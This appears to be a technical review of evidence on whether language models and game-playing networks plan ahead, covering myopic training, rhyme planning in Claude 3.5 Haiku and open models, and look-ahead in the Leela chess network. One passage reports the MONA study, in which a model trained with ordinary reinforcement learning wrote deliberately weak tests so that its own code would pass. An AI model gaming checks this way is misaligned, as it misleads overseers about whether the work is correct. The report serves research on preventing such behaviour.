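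Part of this larger gap may come from where they placed the stop-gradient. Attention reads an earlier hidden state through two sets of weights, one for how much attention the state receives and one for what it passes on. Wu and colleagues treat these weights as belonging to the later position, so its loss still trains them. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after these weights have acted, which would also prevent the later loss from improving how the network reads earlier states. That restricts training more than removing pre-caching alone, so anyone who reports a myopia gap should say exactly where they stopped the gradient.

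### Features that arrive through shared weights

Myopic training does not remove another reason a feature can appear at a position where it has no immediate use. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position will also run at others. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. To remove it, they gave the first part of each sequence its own weights.

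In one of their tests, a network read ten random tokens and then had to predict ten more, drawn from whichever tokens had been most frequent so far. Knowing the most frequent token doesn't help predict the first ten, but a probe could still read it at those positions in ordinary networks. The probe did worst when the researchers removed both pre-caching and circuit sharing, and better when they allowed either one. A myopic network can therefore contain readable information that only later positions need.

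The board game Othello gives a more natural example. Rofin and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far, and probed it for the contents of each square. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, but the network represented them anyway, though less accurately than the rest. A researcher might easily take this for preparation for later moves. To find out, Rofin and colleagues repeated the whole training run and added up how far each part of the gradient had pushed the network towards these features. The 95% intervals for the squares that didn't matter were:

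| Part of the gradient | Influence |
|---|---|
| Present prediction | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later predictions, through this hidden state (pre-caching) | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Paths that bypass this hidden state (circuit sharing) | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Pre-caching contributed to the network's tracking of squares, but circuit sharing probably contributed more. The network keeps track of a square mainly because the same square matters at other points in the game. The results come from only one Othello network, so the exact figures may not hold for another.

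A rhyme feature at a line break could have the same origin. Near the end of the line, a representation of "rabbit" helps to predict the next word, and the weights that compute it there also run at the line break. If a myopic model also has the feature at the line break, pre-caching isn't needed to explain it, but the feature may still be useless at that position. Testing for this would also require giving the two positions separate weights, which is practical only in small networks.

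### What the comparison decides about planning

Pre-caching does not prove that a network is planning. The network that stores $\sin(10x_n)$ has no goal and makes no choice, because it stores the same value whatever it must later output. Much pre-caching is probably bookkeeping of this kind. For example, to continue a repeated phrase, a transformer can mark each token with the one before it, then find a token whose mark matches the current token and copy it. The marks may not help predict the next token at the positions where the network makes them. No myopic network learned the task in another of Rofin and colleagues' tests, which required marks like these. A large gap may therefore reflect a need to store information about earlier tokens more than any commitment to a future output.

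Planning doesn't require pre-caching either. A myopic model can learn to choose "an" because of "accountant", or "starving" because of "rabbit", since both choices lower the loss on the next token. Myopic training is a more direct test at the line break, where the next word is "His" and the choice of rhyme has little effect on that word.

To test this, a researcher could train an ordinary and a myopic model on verse, then probe and patch both at the line break. If only the ordinary model stored a rhyme there that affected the ending, pre-caching would be a good explanation. The two models should be about equally good at rhyming, since otherwise the myopic model might lack the stored rhyme only because it is worse at verse. None of the experiments above included this comparison. An overall gap of 0.12 is not a substitute, because a few important tokens, such as rhymes, could depend entirely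 on pre-caching and barely change the average.

For finished models that are too expensive to retrain, Rofin and colleagues propose a rough substitute. They set a feature to zero at one position, measure how much the predictions change at each later step, and compute

$$Q = \frac{\text{total change in the predictions after the next token}}{\text{change in the prediction of the next token}}$$

A high $Q$ suggests that the feature mainly serves later positions, whereas an ordinary intervention may measure only its effect on them. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, features for code and other formal text were over-represented among both the highest and the lowest values of $Q$.

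Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens a few places ahead from Gemma's hidden states. The map relied less on features with high $Q$ than on features that served the next token. They take this as strong evidence that models can predict later tokens because of breadcrumbs and not implicit planning. The evidence is convincing for typical text, but less so for planning in general. A feature that commits the model to a rhyme would be active in very few passages, so using it would do little to improve the predictions of a map trained on a broad collection of text. In addition, $Q$ describes a feature's effects in the finished model and is only approximately linked to the gradient that produced the feature.

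### Training on more than the next token

Myopic training is a clean baseline only if the loss at each position depends on predicting just the next token. Some models, including DeepSeek-V3, are trained to predict several tokens at once from the same hidden state. Representing a later token then lowers the loss at the current position, so the model can still learn that representation with a stop-gradient between positions.

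This extra training can make a large difference. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on logic puzzles in which the right first step depends on the whole solution. Networks trained to predict only the next token solved 10.4% of the puzzles, and networks trained to predict seven tokens solved 87.5%, although both wrote their answers one token at a time. On an arithmetic puzzle, the improvement was much smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%. The paper also proves that, for a simplified network on a path-finding task, the additional prediction gives the first layer its own training signal, which teaches it to attend to the destination first.

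Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, argue that predicting several tokens mostly captures short-range dependencies, and instead train models to predict a summary of the longer future. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) has a model produce several internal predictions of coming tokens before it commits to the next one. A representation of the future is unsurprising in all these models because their training targets include it. To test whether a model learned such a representation for the sake of later tokens, the baseline should be a network trained only on the next token, with the stop-gradient in place.

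### Networks that play games

A chess network that receives one board and returns one move has no myopic counterpart. Nothing it computes for this move is available when it chooses the next, so there is no gradient from later moves for myopic training to remove. If such a network represents later moves, it must have learned to do so because they help it evaluate the current board or similar ones.

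The recurrent Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied carries a hidden state from one move to the next, so the loss at a later move can train what the agent stores at an earlier one. A stop-gradient between moves would prevent this. The network also runs its layers several times within each move, and gradients should still flow through those repetitions because they all help compute the current move.

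This alone would not make the agent's training myopic, because the rewards also connect the present to the future. In the setup that Taufeeque and colleagues followed, which *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes, the agent receives 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, and it pays 0.01 for every step. Reinforcement learning normally trains each action on the sum of present and future rewards,

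$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the last box is 20 steps from its target. The first 19 steps each cost 0.01 whichever way the agent moves, and only the later reward makes some of them better than others. With gradients cut but $\gamma$ near 1, the agent still learns to prefer those steps. A myopic baseline for this agent therefore needs two changes.

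| Change to the training | What the agent no longer has an incentive to learn | What it can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient between moves | Storing information for later moves | Choosing a push for the reward it leads to |
| Discount of zero | Choosing a push for its later reward | Storing information that helps to earn an immediate reward at a later move |

An agent trained with both changes would probably solve few levels, because almost every Sokoban puzzle requires pushes whose benefit comes later. This limits its value as a baseline, since a probe may find no plan in it because it has hardly learned the game. Applying the changes one at a time would be more informative.

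### When a reward depends on the whole answer

Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, usually after training on text. In the simplest version, the model writes an answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$, receives a reward $R$ for the whole of it, and changes its weights along

$$R\sum_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token it wrote. Every term in this sum splits, as before, into a part for the computation at the token's own position and parts for earlier positions. A stop-gradient removes the latter. But $R$ multiplies what is left, and it depends on tokens that the model wrote afterwards.

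In ordinary training, the model learns to write "starving" because that word came next in an existing text. It gains nothing from choosing a word that would make the rest of the line easier to predict, because the text is already fixed. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blindness. If training instead rewards a good rhyme at the end, the model learns to write "starving" because that word led to a successful couplet. This can reinforce choosing present words for the sake of later ones, even when every gradient between positions is cut.

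In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass, which earned it a high reward in the second step. When they trained each step only on its own reward, together with an overseer's approval, the model didn't learn to do this. The difference is good evidence that the first model wrote weak tests because of the reward they led to later.

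Farquhar and colleagues point out that a myopically trained agent can still act sensibly over long periods. Their method relies on this, since the overseer approves of actions that seem useful for the future. Anyone who uses such an agent as a baseline should therefore check whether its immediate reward includes a judgment of future usefulness. If a judge scores each line of a poem partly by how easy it will be to rhyme, an agent trained with a discount factor of zero can still learn to prepare for rhymes.

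## Rhyming couplets: how the evidence stands up

The most detailed evidence that a language model plans its verse comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so most researchers can't repeat the experiments, and several have looked for the same behaviour in open models instead. Their conclusions range from planning in every model to almost none, but their measurements agree much more closely.

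### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line. They found that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features at the line break for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then strengthened the features that make the model write "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers found these steps in their replacement model, so they checked them by intervening on Haiku itself.

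The researchers first tested whether the position of the intervention mattered. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, doing this at one token of the couplet at a time. The intervention affected the final word only when they made it at the line break.

The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line changed to suit "habit" instead. *What's the plan?* quotes one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is evidence of backward planning, because the same features influence both the ending and the words that lead up to it.

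For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues randomly sampled 25 poems and added the feature for either "rabbit" or "green". The model, Haiku, ended its line on the corresponding word 70% of the time. If each poem counts as one observation, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 84%.

The published successes vary in how well the earlier words lead up to the ending. After a first line about moonlight, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "verdant" leads naturally to "green", but nothing prepares for the same ending in "who tried to be helpful and green", which it wrote after a first line about a bot named Claude. One of the "rabbit" examples ends on "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal more than for the word. The 70% measures how often the line ended as intended, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often the earlier words led up to the ending.

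The researchers reported finding features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some features or because Haiku doesn't always plan. The 70% therefore shows what Haiku does when a researcher supplies a target word, not how often it chooses one on its own.

The other token positions serve as a baseline. The two added words also act as controls for each other, because a general disturbance would not produce "green" in one case and "rabbit" in the other. But the account of the poem experiments includes neither results for randomly chosen features nor the steering strength.

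Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, may behave similarly. Anthropic published a description of it planning to end the same couplet on "rabbit". According to the commentator Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, that description came from the hidden state at the line break. This is evidence, at most, that "rabbit" was present in that state. Anthropic had also published the finished couplet in 2025, so it may have been in Opus 4.6's training data, and the model may simply have recognised it.

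### The regeneration test

In *What's the plan?*, the researchers tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. They used 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night". They averaged the hidden states over 85 of the lines in each family. The steering direction was the difference between two families' averages, multiplied by 1.5. They added this to a single hidden state, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. Each model then wrote 50 second lines for each of the 20 remaining first lines.

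Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

To find out whether the second line leads up to its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. If the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", it now saw only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it still tended to choose a word that rhymes with "brick", the line itself must make that rhyme more likely.

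Some rhymes will turn up by accident, so the test needs a chance level. Let $p_{c,f}$ be the share of lines written to rhyme with family $c$ whose new last word belongs to family $f$. Averaged over the ten families, the comparison is between

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{c} p_{c,c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{90}\sum_{c\neq f} p_{c,f}$$

The left side is how often the original rhyme comes back, and the right side is how often any particular other rhyme family appears. This baseline is sensible because a family that ends many lines of verse whatever came before, such as "light" and "night", raises both averages equally. All 23 models scored above chance.

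However, the baseline doesn't remove the effect of topic. A first line that ends in "night" is more likely than most to mention the moon or the stars. If the second line stays on that subject, "light" and "bright" become likely endings even for a model that doesn't use the rhyme to generate the rest of the line.

The steered lines answer part of this objection. Each followed a first line with the old rhyme and topic, but when the researchers removed that first line, the models completed the steered lines with the new rhyme nearly as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original rhyme. The first line's topic can't explain this, but the steering direction might. It comes from lines that end in words like "night" and "light", so it may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound. When steered towards this rhyme family, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light"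 instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". The model may have been working towards a rhyme, or the direction may have made it write about light.

A better control would be to have the same model continue each first line in prose, with a sentence of about the same length, and then run the regeneration test on that sentence. The prose would share the verse's topic but would not need to rhyme. Only the amount by which the verse's result exceeded the prose's would count as preparation for the rhyme.

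A model could also pass the test by choosing its rhyme late. In another steered example, Gemma 2 9B ended a line with "sun and rain" in place of "every trick". Few words other than "rain" fit after "sun and", so a model that chose the new rhyme just before writing those two words would pass, even if it had written the rest of the line without having chosen an ending. This would still be backward planning, since the choice of "rain" affected earlier words, but only the two immediately before it.

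The researchers' own analysis of Gemma 2 9B points in this direction. In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next word. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they significantly affect the prediction only at certain positions, usually towards the end of the second line.

### Does steering the last word change a plan or the input?

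Changing the hidden state at the last word is close to editing the prompt, for example by replacing "fright" with "fear". This is especially true in the early layers, where the state still mainly represents the word itself. In *What's the plan?*, steering at that position typically worked in the lower layers. Ma and Rui patched the same position, and four of the five successful completions they print come from patches in the first three layers. An improvising model should also rhyme with the new word after such a patch. None of these studies reports asking the altered model to repeat the first line, which would show whether it still reads the original word.

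Ma and Rui compared this position with the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They used five pairs of prompts, each pair identical except for the last word of the first line, and sampled 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the second line used the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
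|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes alone would have suggested a different conclusion. In the largest model of each family, and in every Gemma-3 model, they predicted the rhyme more accurately from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3 the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. A copy of the rhyme word could produce such a gap, and Ma and Rui didn't include a text-only predictor to rule this out. They also tested probes on ordinary text, where accuracy eight tokens ahead fell to the level of guessing from word frequencies.

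### What Gemma-3-27B stores at the line break

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stops working at around layer 30, and patching the line break starts working at about the same depth. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Patching a single layer at the line break worked best at layer 33, where 63% of completions used the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%).

The interval is wide because it rests on five pairs of prompts, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui rightly resampled whole pairs rather than single completions, but with only five pairs this tends to make intervals too narrow. They cross-checked the result with steering, using ten rhyme families and 20 new prompts for each combination. Steering changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B, and almost never at the line break of Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The difference between the models is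 therefore probably real, even if the exact rate is uncertain.

Ma and Rui traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They first ran the original prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced, and recorded what each head then contributed at the line break. They then ran the unmodified prompt and inserted the recorded contributions of the chosen heads. With five heads, 57% of completions used the new rhyme, about 90% of the 63% they got by replacing the whole hidden state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did heads chosen for attending to the comma. They tested so few prompts that the uncertainty range around the 90% extends beyond 100%.

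Ma and Rui also replaced hidden states with zeros, or with states from a sentence about the weather, and the new rhyme almost never appeared. They report these two controls only for the last word, although their main claim is about the line break. This gap is small because a general disturbance is unlikely to produce one particular rhyme.

The information that the five heads pass on is harder to identify. When the model processes the line break, three of them put at least 95% of their attention on the last word of the first line. They could be copying the sound of "fright" to the line break, where the model could read it later when it needs a rhyme. In that case, Gemma-3-27B stores part of the input at the line break and may not choose an ending until later. The prompts also included the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment couldn't show whether the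 stored rhyme would have changed those words.

*What's the plan?* describes a feature of Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". The feature is active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, even though both lines end in words that rhyme with "night". A model that copied the preceding word at every line break would activate the feature in both places. Gemma 2 9B activates it only where a rhyme is still to come, which suggests that the feature has something to do with the next line. A similar feature found in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at line breaks.

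The other result comes from trying to steer the models towards a specific word, "night" or "light", after a first line that ends in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a change of ending can't come from a change in the sound of the first line. Steering at the line break shifted the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. The test used a single prompt, and the steering directions came from a handful of couplets. Still, the result suggests that these models store mainly a sound, and that the larger one may also store something about the word.

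This is the clearest difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had features at the line break for the words "rabbit" and "habit". Neither word appears in the first line, so a copy of "grab it" wouldn't contain those features.

### Qwen-3 looks back for its rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in the Qwen-3 family, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model they analysed, with 14 billion parameters, rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. For each model, they took up to 100 couplets that rhymed and traced which features had produced the last word.

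The larger models write most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that normally precede the end of a line of verse become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and bring over features for its sound, such as a feature for words that rhyme with "stayed". The sound features then stay active until the model writes a word that fits.

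Hanna and Ameisen tested this account by strengthening the near-the-end features early in the line. Models with more than 0.6 billion weights then rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed the same features, the larger models rhymed in under 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed. The lines remained fluent, so the suppression hadn't simply broken the models.

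To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a rhyme from another couplet. The 14B model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its usual 60%. They count this as forward planning, but the intervention may simply have made the model represent the first line as ending in a different sound.

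To test whether the steered line prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed its last word and had the model fill it in with the steering still on. They did the same with the line the model had originally written for the old rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often from that line than from the original. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both, as one would expect if the model picks the rhyme at the last moment.

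This test could have missed a modest amount of preparation, because the researchers multiplied the new rhyme's features by seven, which may be enough to override the effect of the line's own wording. The results for the 8B and 14B models did lean slightly towards planning. In these two models, steering also changed the words before the rhyme, and it changed them earlier in the line than random sampling did. In the two smallest models, it affected those words no more than sampling did. So the rhyme features do influence the line's wording in the larger Qwen models, but there is little sign that the new wording suits the new rhyme.

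### A stress test on small models

The newest study, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tests whether four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights show the same result as Haiku. Jacopin gave the models the first three lines of a four-line poem, added at the final line break a feature for a particular word, and let them write the last line. The experiment produced 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and feature set.

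The added word usually appeared immediately. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, "around" opened 703 of 720 lines when Jacopin added it and also suppressed the original rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where adding the word changed the next token but the line still ended on the poem's existing rhyme.

The Gemma result makes Haiku's behaviour more impressive. If the feature simply encouraged Haiku to write "rabbit", the word should have appeared at the start of the line, as it did in Gemma. Haiku instead wrote several other words first and ended the line with "rabbit", so the feature seems to act as a target for the end of the line.

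Jacopin's figures also show that a scoring rule can easily mislead. The intervention raised the number of Gemma 2 2B's lines that ended in the new rhyme from 21 to 38 out of 720, but many of the 38 just repeated the word that the intervention had put in. If lines where the added word came before the ending are excluded, the intervention lowered the count from 20 to 4.

The features may have been the problem. Jacopin chose them because they make the model more likely to write a given word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished rhyme. Jacopin therefore ran another test without features, replacing the whole hidden state at the line break with one from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line. Gemma 2 2B used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to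 detect a rate of about 1.4%. The two hidden states differed, so the line break held some information about the word before it, but that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), had seemed to confirm the result for Haiku in small models. Jacopin reported in April that steering had a sharp effect at exactly one position. According to a July correction, this position was the last token before the rhyme, not the line break. Any steering has the most influence there because it acts directly on the next word. In the later study, randomly chosen features also tended to have their greatest effect at that token. A single sharp peak is therefore evidence of planning only if it lies well before the word it affects, as it did in Haiku.

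Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, and tests on small models don't show whether Haiku plans. Jacopin's result does fit the other work on Gemma. Ma and Rui found no effect at the line break in any Gemma-3 model below 27 billion parameters, and Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B improvises its completion of the carrot couplet.

### How much the studies disagree

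All the studies of larger open models find that changing the end of the first line changes the rhyme. They also largely agree on which models use the line break. *What's the plan?* and Ma and Rui both single out Gemma 3 27B. The only other open model with a clear effect there is Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size can't fully explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B shows no effect at the line break and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does.

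The researchers draw different conclusions from an effect at the last word. *What's the plan?* treats it as evidence that the model represents the planned rhyme at that point, and on that basis finds planning in all 23 models. Ma and Rui say that the same kind of model "conditions on" the rhyme word. Their description is safer because it claims only that the model uses the word, which an improvising model would also do.

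The disagreement about backward planning is more substantial, because *What's the plan?* and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen-3 models and reached different conclusions. But their tests measure different things. The regeneration test removes the first line and the steering, and measures whether the rhyme can be guessed from the second line alone. Hanna and Ameisen keep the steering on, and test whether the second line makes the new rhyme any easier to reach. If the last few words hint at the rhyme, the model can pass the regeneration test. With strong steering, it may also be able to end almost any line on the new rhyme, in which case the second line would make no difference in Hanna and Ameisen's test. We would expect both results from a model that chooses its rhyme a few words before the end.

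The table sets each study against the claims, except for search, which none of them tested.

| Study | Presence | Forward planning | Backward planning | Main baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Yes, for particular words | Yes, from the line break | Yes in examples, but no overall rate | Other positions; a second added word |
| *What’s the plan?* (23 open models) | Yes | From the line break in two models; elsewhere it may be the input | Above chance, but topic or a late choice could explain it | Other rhyme families; unsteered lines |
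| Hanna and Ameisen (Qwen-3) | Yes, at the end of the first line | Yes in larger models, though it may be the input | Little, mostly in short phrases | Random sampling; the original line |
| Ma and Rui (Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3) | Yes in the largest models, without a text-only predictor | From the line break in Gemma-3-27B only, where it may be a copy of the rhyme sound | Not measured | Ordinary text; zeros and an unrelated sentence; random heads |
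| Jacopin (four small models) | No rhyme features concentrated at the line break | Not found | Not found | Random features and directions; random weights; a donor line with the same rhyme |

The simplest explanation for most open models is that they look back for the rhyme and choose a word late in the line. Gemma-3-27B first moves the rhyme information to the line break, but it may still choose the word late. Good evidence of an early word choice exists only for Haiku, and it comes from one laboratory.

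### The missing experiment

An experiment to test whether a model chooses its rhyme word early or improvises it should change the intended word but keep the rhyme sound the same. For the carrot couplet, that means steering between "rabbit" and "habit". Both rhyme with "grab it", so steering from one to the other should have no effect if the model has stored only the sound.

The researcher would steer at the line break while the model writes the first half of the second line, and then restore the original hidden state. She would also have the model repeat the first line, to check that it still reads the carrot and "grab it" correctly. The first half of the second line should already suit the word she steered towards if the model chooses its rhyme early, but should suit both words about equally if it improvises.

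To measure this, she could cut each line after its first $t$ words, remove the first line of the couplet, and ask a separate language model which of the two words will end the line. Let $o^R_t$ be an opening written under steering towards "rabbit", and $o^H_t$ one written under steering towards "habit". The score is then

$$S_t = \log\frac{p(\text{rabbit}\mid o^R_t)}{p(\text{habit}\mid o^R_t)} - \log\frac{p(\text{rabbit}\mid o^H_t)}{p(\text{habit}\mid o^H_t)}$$

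averaged over many lines. If "rabbit" is simply the likelier word, both terms rise equally and the difference stays the same. Both openings also follow the same first line, so its topic cancels out too. With early choice, $S_t$ should be above zero within the first few words. With improvisation, it should stay near zero until just before the rhyme.

The score has to include every line, even those that don't end on the intended word. Sampling many second lines without steering and sorting them by their endings would make $S_t$ positive even without a plan, because an improvising model also ends on "rabbit" more often after an opening that happens to suit rabbits.

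Steering could also make the model write about rabbits from the first word, for the same reason that "around" opened so many of Jacopin's lines. The researcher should therefore report separately on openings that contain the target word or a close relative such as "hare". As a control, she could also apply the same steering to a prompt for prose, which doesn't have to end on a particular word. If the prose openings suit "rabbit" as well as the verse openings do, the steering has changed the subject rather than the planned ending.

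The experiment would need far more than five prompts. The interval for Gemma-3-27B extended 15 percentage points either side of the estimate. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the number of independent prompts, narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 45 pairs. Gemma-3-27B would be the natural starting point, since its line break affects the rhyme. Qwen3-32B would make a good comparison, because a probe can read the rhyme at its line break but patching that position has almost no effect.

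## Chess: how the evidence stands up

Chess is a cleaner test than verse because a computer can check which move wins and what should follow it. Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program. In normal play, Leela combines a neural network with a search program that tries out continuations and uses the network to judge them. To look for planning inside the network, researchers switch the search off. The network receives one board and, in a single pass through its layers, gives each legal move a probability. It still plays well. An online account that used a slightly smaller network this way reached a rating above 2600, far better than most amateurs.

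The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own hidden state at every layer. Attention can carry information between any two squares. The score of a move depends only on the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network might also store future moves in the hidden states of the squares those moves involve. They use "move" for one player's turn, so if White starts, the third move is White's second.

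### Two ways to find a sacrifice

In one of the paper's examples, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that plays the knight move may be looking ahead to the rook move, or it may only recognise a pattern on the current board in which such a sacrifice usually works.

The patterns may be complex. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), an online essay by a critic writing as p.b., argues that Leela may have learned "multi-move patterns". These include conditions about later moves, such as whether a rook can reach h4. A network would need many examples to learn all the details that make such a pattern work or fail. A network that worked out the consequences of moves could cope better with unfamiliar positions.

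Leela's training could produce either, since it rewards the network for predicting which moves the search program will prefer. Both explanations also predict that information about h4 will affect the choice of the knight move, so this finding alone can't show which is correct.

### A weaker network as the baseline

To rule out simple heuristics, Jenner and colleagues used a much smaller chess network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 weights. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

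The researchers also used the small network to choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the boards that cut Leela's probability for the original winning move to below 10% but hardly lowered the small network's odds for it. Of these, they used the one that changed the small network's preferences least. The original and altered boards should therefore differ in something that matters to Leela but that simple heuristics miss.

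The small network is a fairly good stand-in for simple heuristics. If a trained network can't find the winning move, crude rules such as "capture the queen" are unlikely to explain Leela's success. In a reply to the critical essay, Jenner added that the filter removes puzzles Leela might solve by luck because the first move looks natural.

Little Demon 2 is a much poorer stand-in for multi-move patterns. Leela has about 280 times as many weights, so it may simply have memorised tactics that the smaller network had no room for. Jenner expects most of Leela's weights to store knowledge and patterns. No one has shown that Little Demon 2 never looks ahead, either. It also differs from Leela in design, because it is a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from neighbouring squares. Boards that mislead only Leela may therefore tend to involve pieces that are far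 apart, whether or not they involve future moves.

A series of networks of increasing size would make a better comparison. Choosing the altered boards without using either network would also help. Jenner and colleagues kept only boards on which Leela's preference changed, so their results don't measure how often Leela detects that a follow-up no longer works. A conventional chess engine could list small changes that spoil the follow-up and similar changes that don't. A researcher could then count how often Leela responds correctly. A network that relies on stored patterns should do worse on the more unusual changes.

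### What the interventions found

Jenner and colleagues replaced the hidden state of one square at one layer with its counterpart from the altered board. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the winning move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability. At layer 10, replacing the state of the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison excludes the altered square, which has a large effect in early layers, and the first move's target square, which has a large effect in late ones.

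The baseline is demanding because it uses the largest of 61 effects in every puzzle. A general disturbance would not single out the third move's target. But the result doesn't show what the hidden state contains, because a condition such as "the rook can safely reach h4" could be stored on the same square and have the same effect.

The researchers then patched attention heads one at a time. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other head. It often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight linking these two squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and generally had more effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so L12H12 is probably one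 route among several.

Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece can move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 such heads, out of 360, for knights, bishops and rooks. For example, if a rook was due to land on h4, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square the rook would come from. They tested only puzzles that continue after the third move, where the piece's new position still matters for later moves. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

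This is their best evidence for look-ahead, because the rook is not yet on h4. A network that registered only present attacks would have little use for information about the rook's moves from there. A network that recognized multi-move patterns might still use it, though, and the random square is a fairly weak control. A stricter control would be another square that the same rook can reach now but doesn't visit in the winning line. If blocking that square did as much harm, the heads would be tracking the rook's possible moves in general rather than one line of play.

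These interventions all test whether Leela needs the information, but not whether the information is enough on its own. A researcher could test that by copying the hidden state for h4 from the original board into the altered one, where the sacrifice no longer works, and checking whether Leela still plays the sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues don't report this test.

### What the probe had to beat

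The probe predicts where the third move will land, given the target square $t_1$ of the first move. It scores each square $y$ by comparing its hidden state with the one at $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $t_3$ is the third move's target, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, $c$ is a learned constant, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela.

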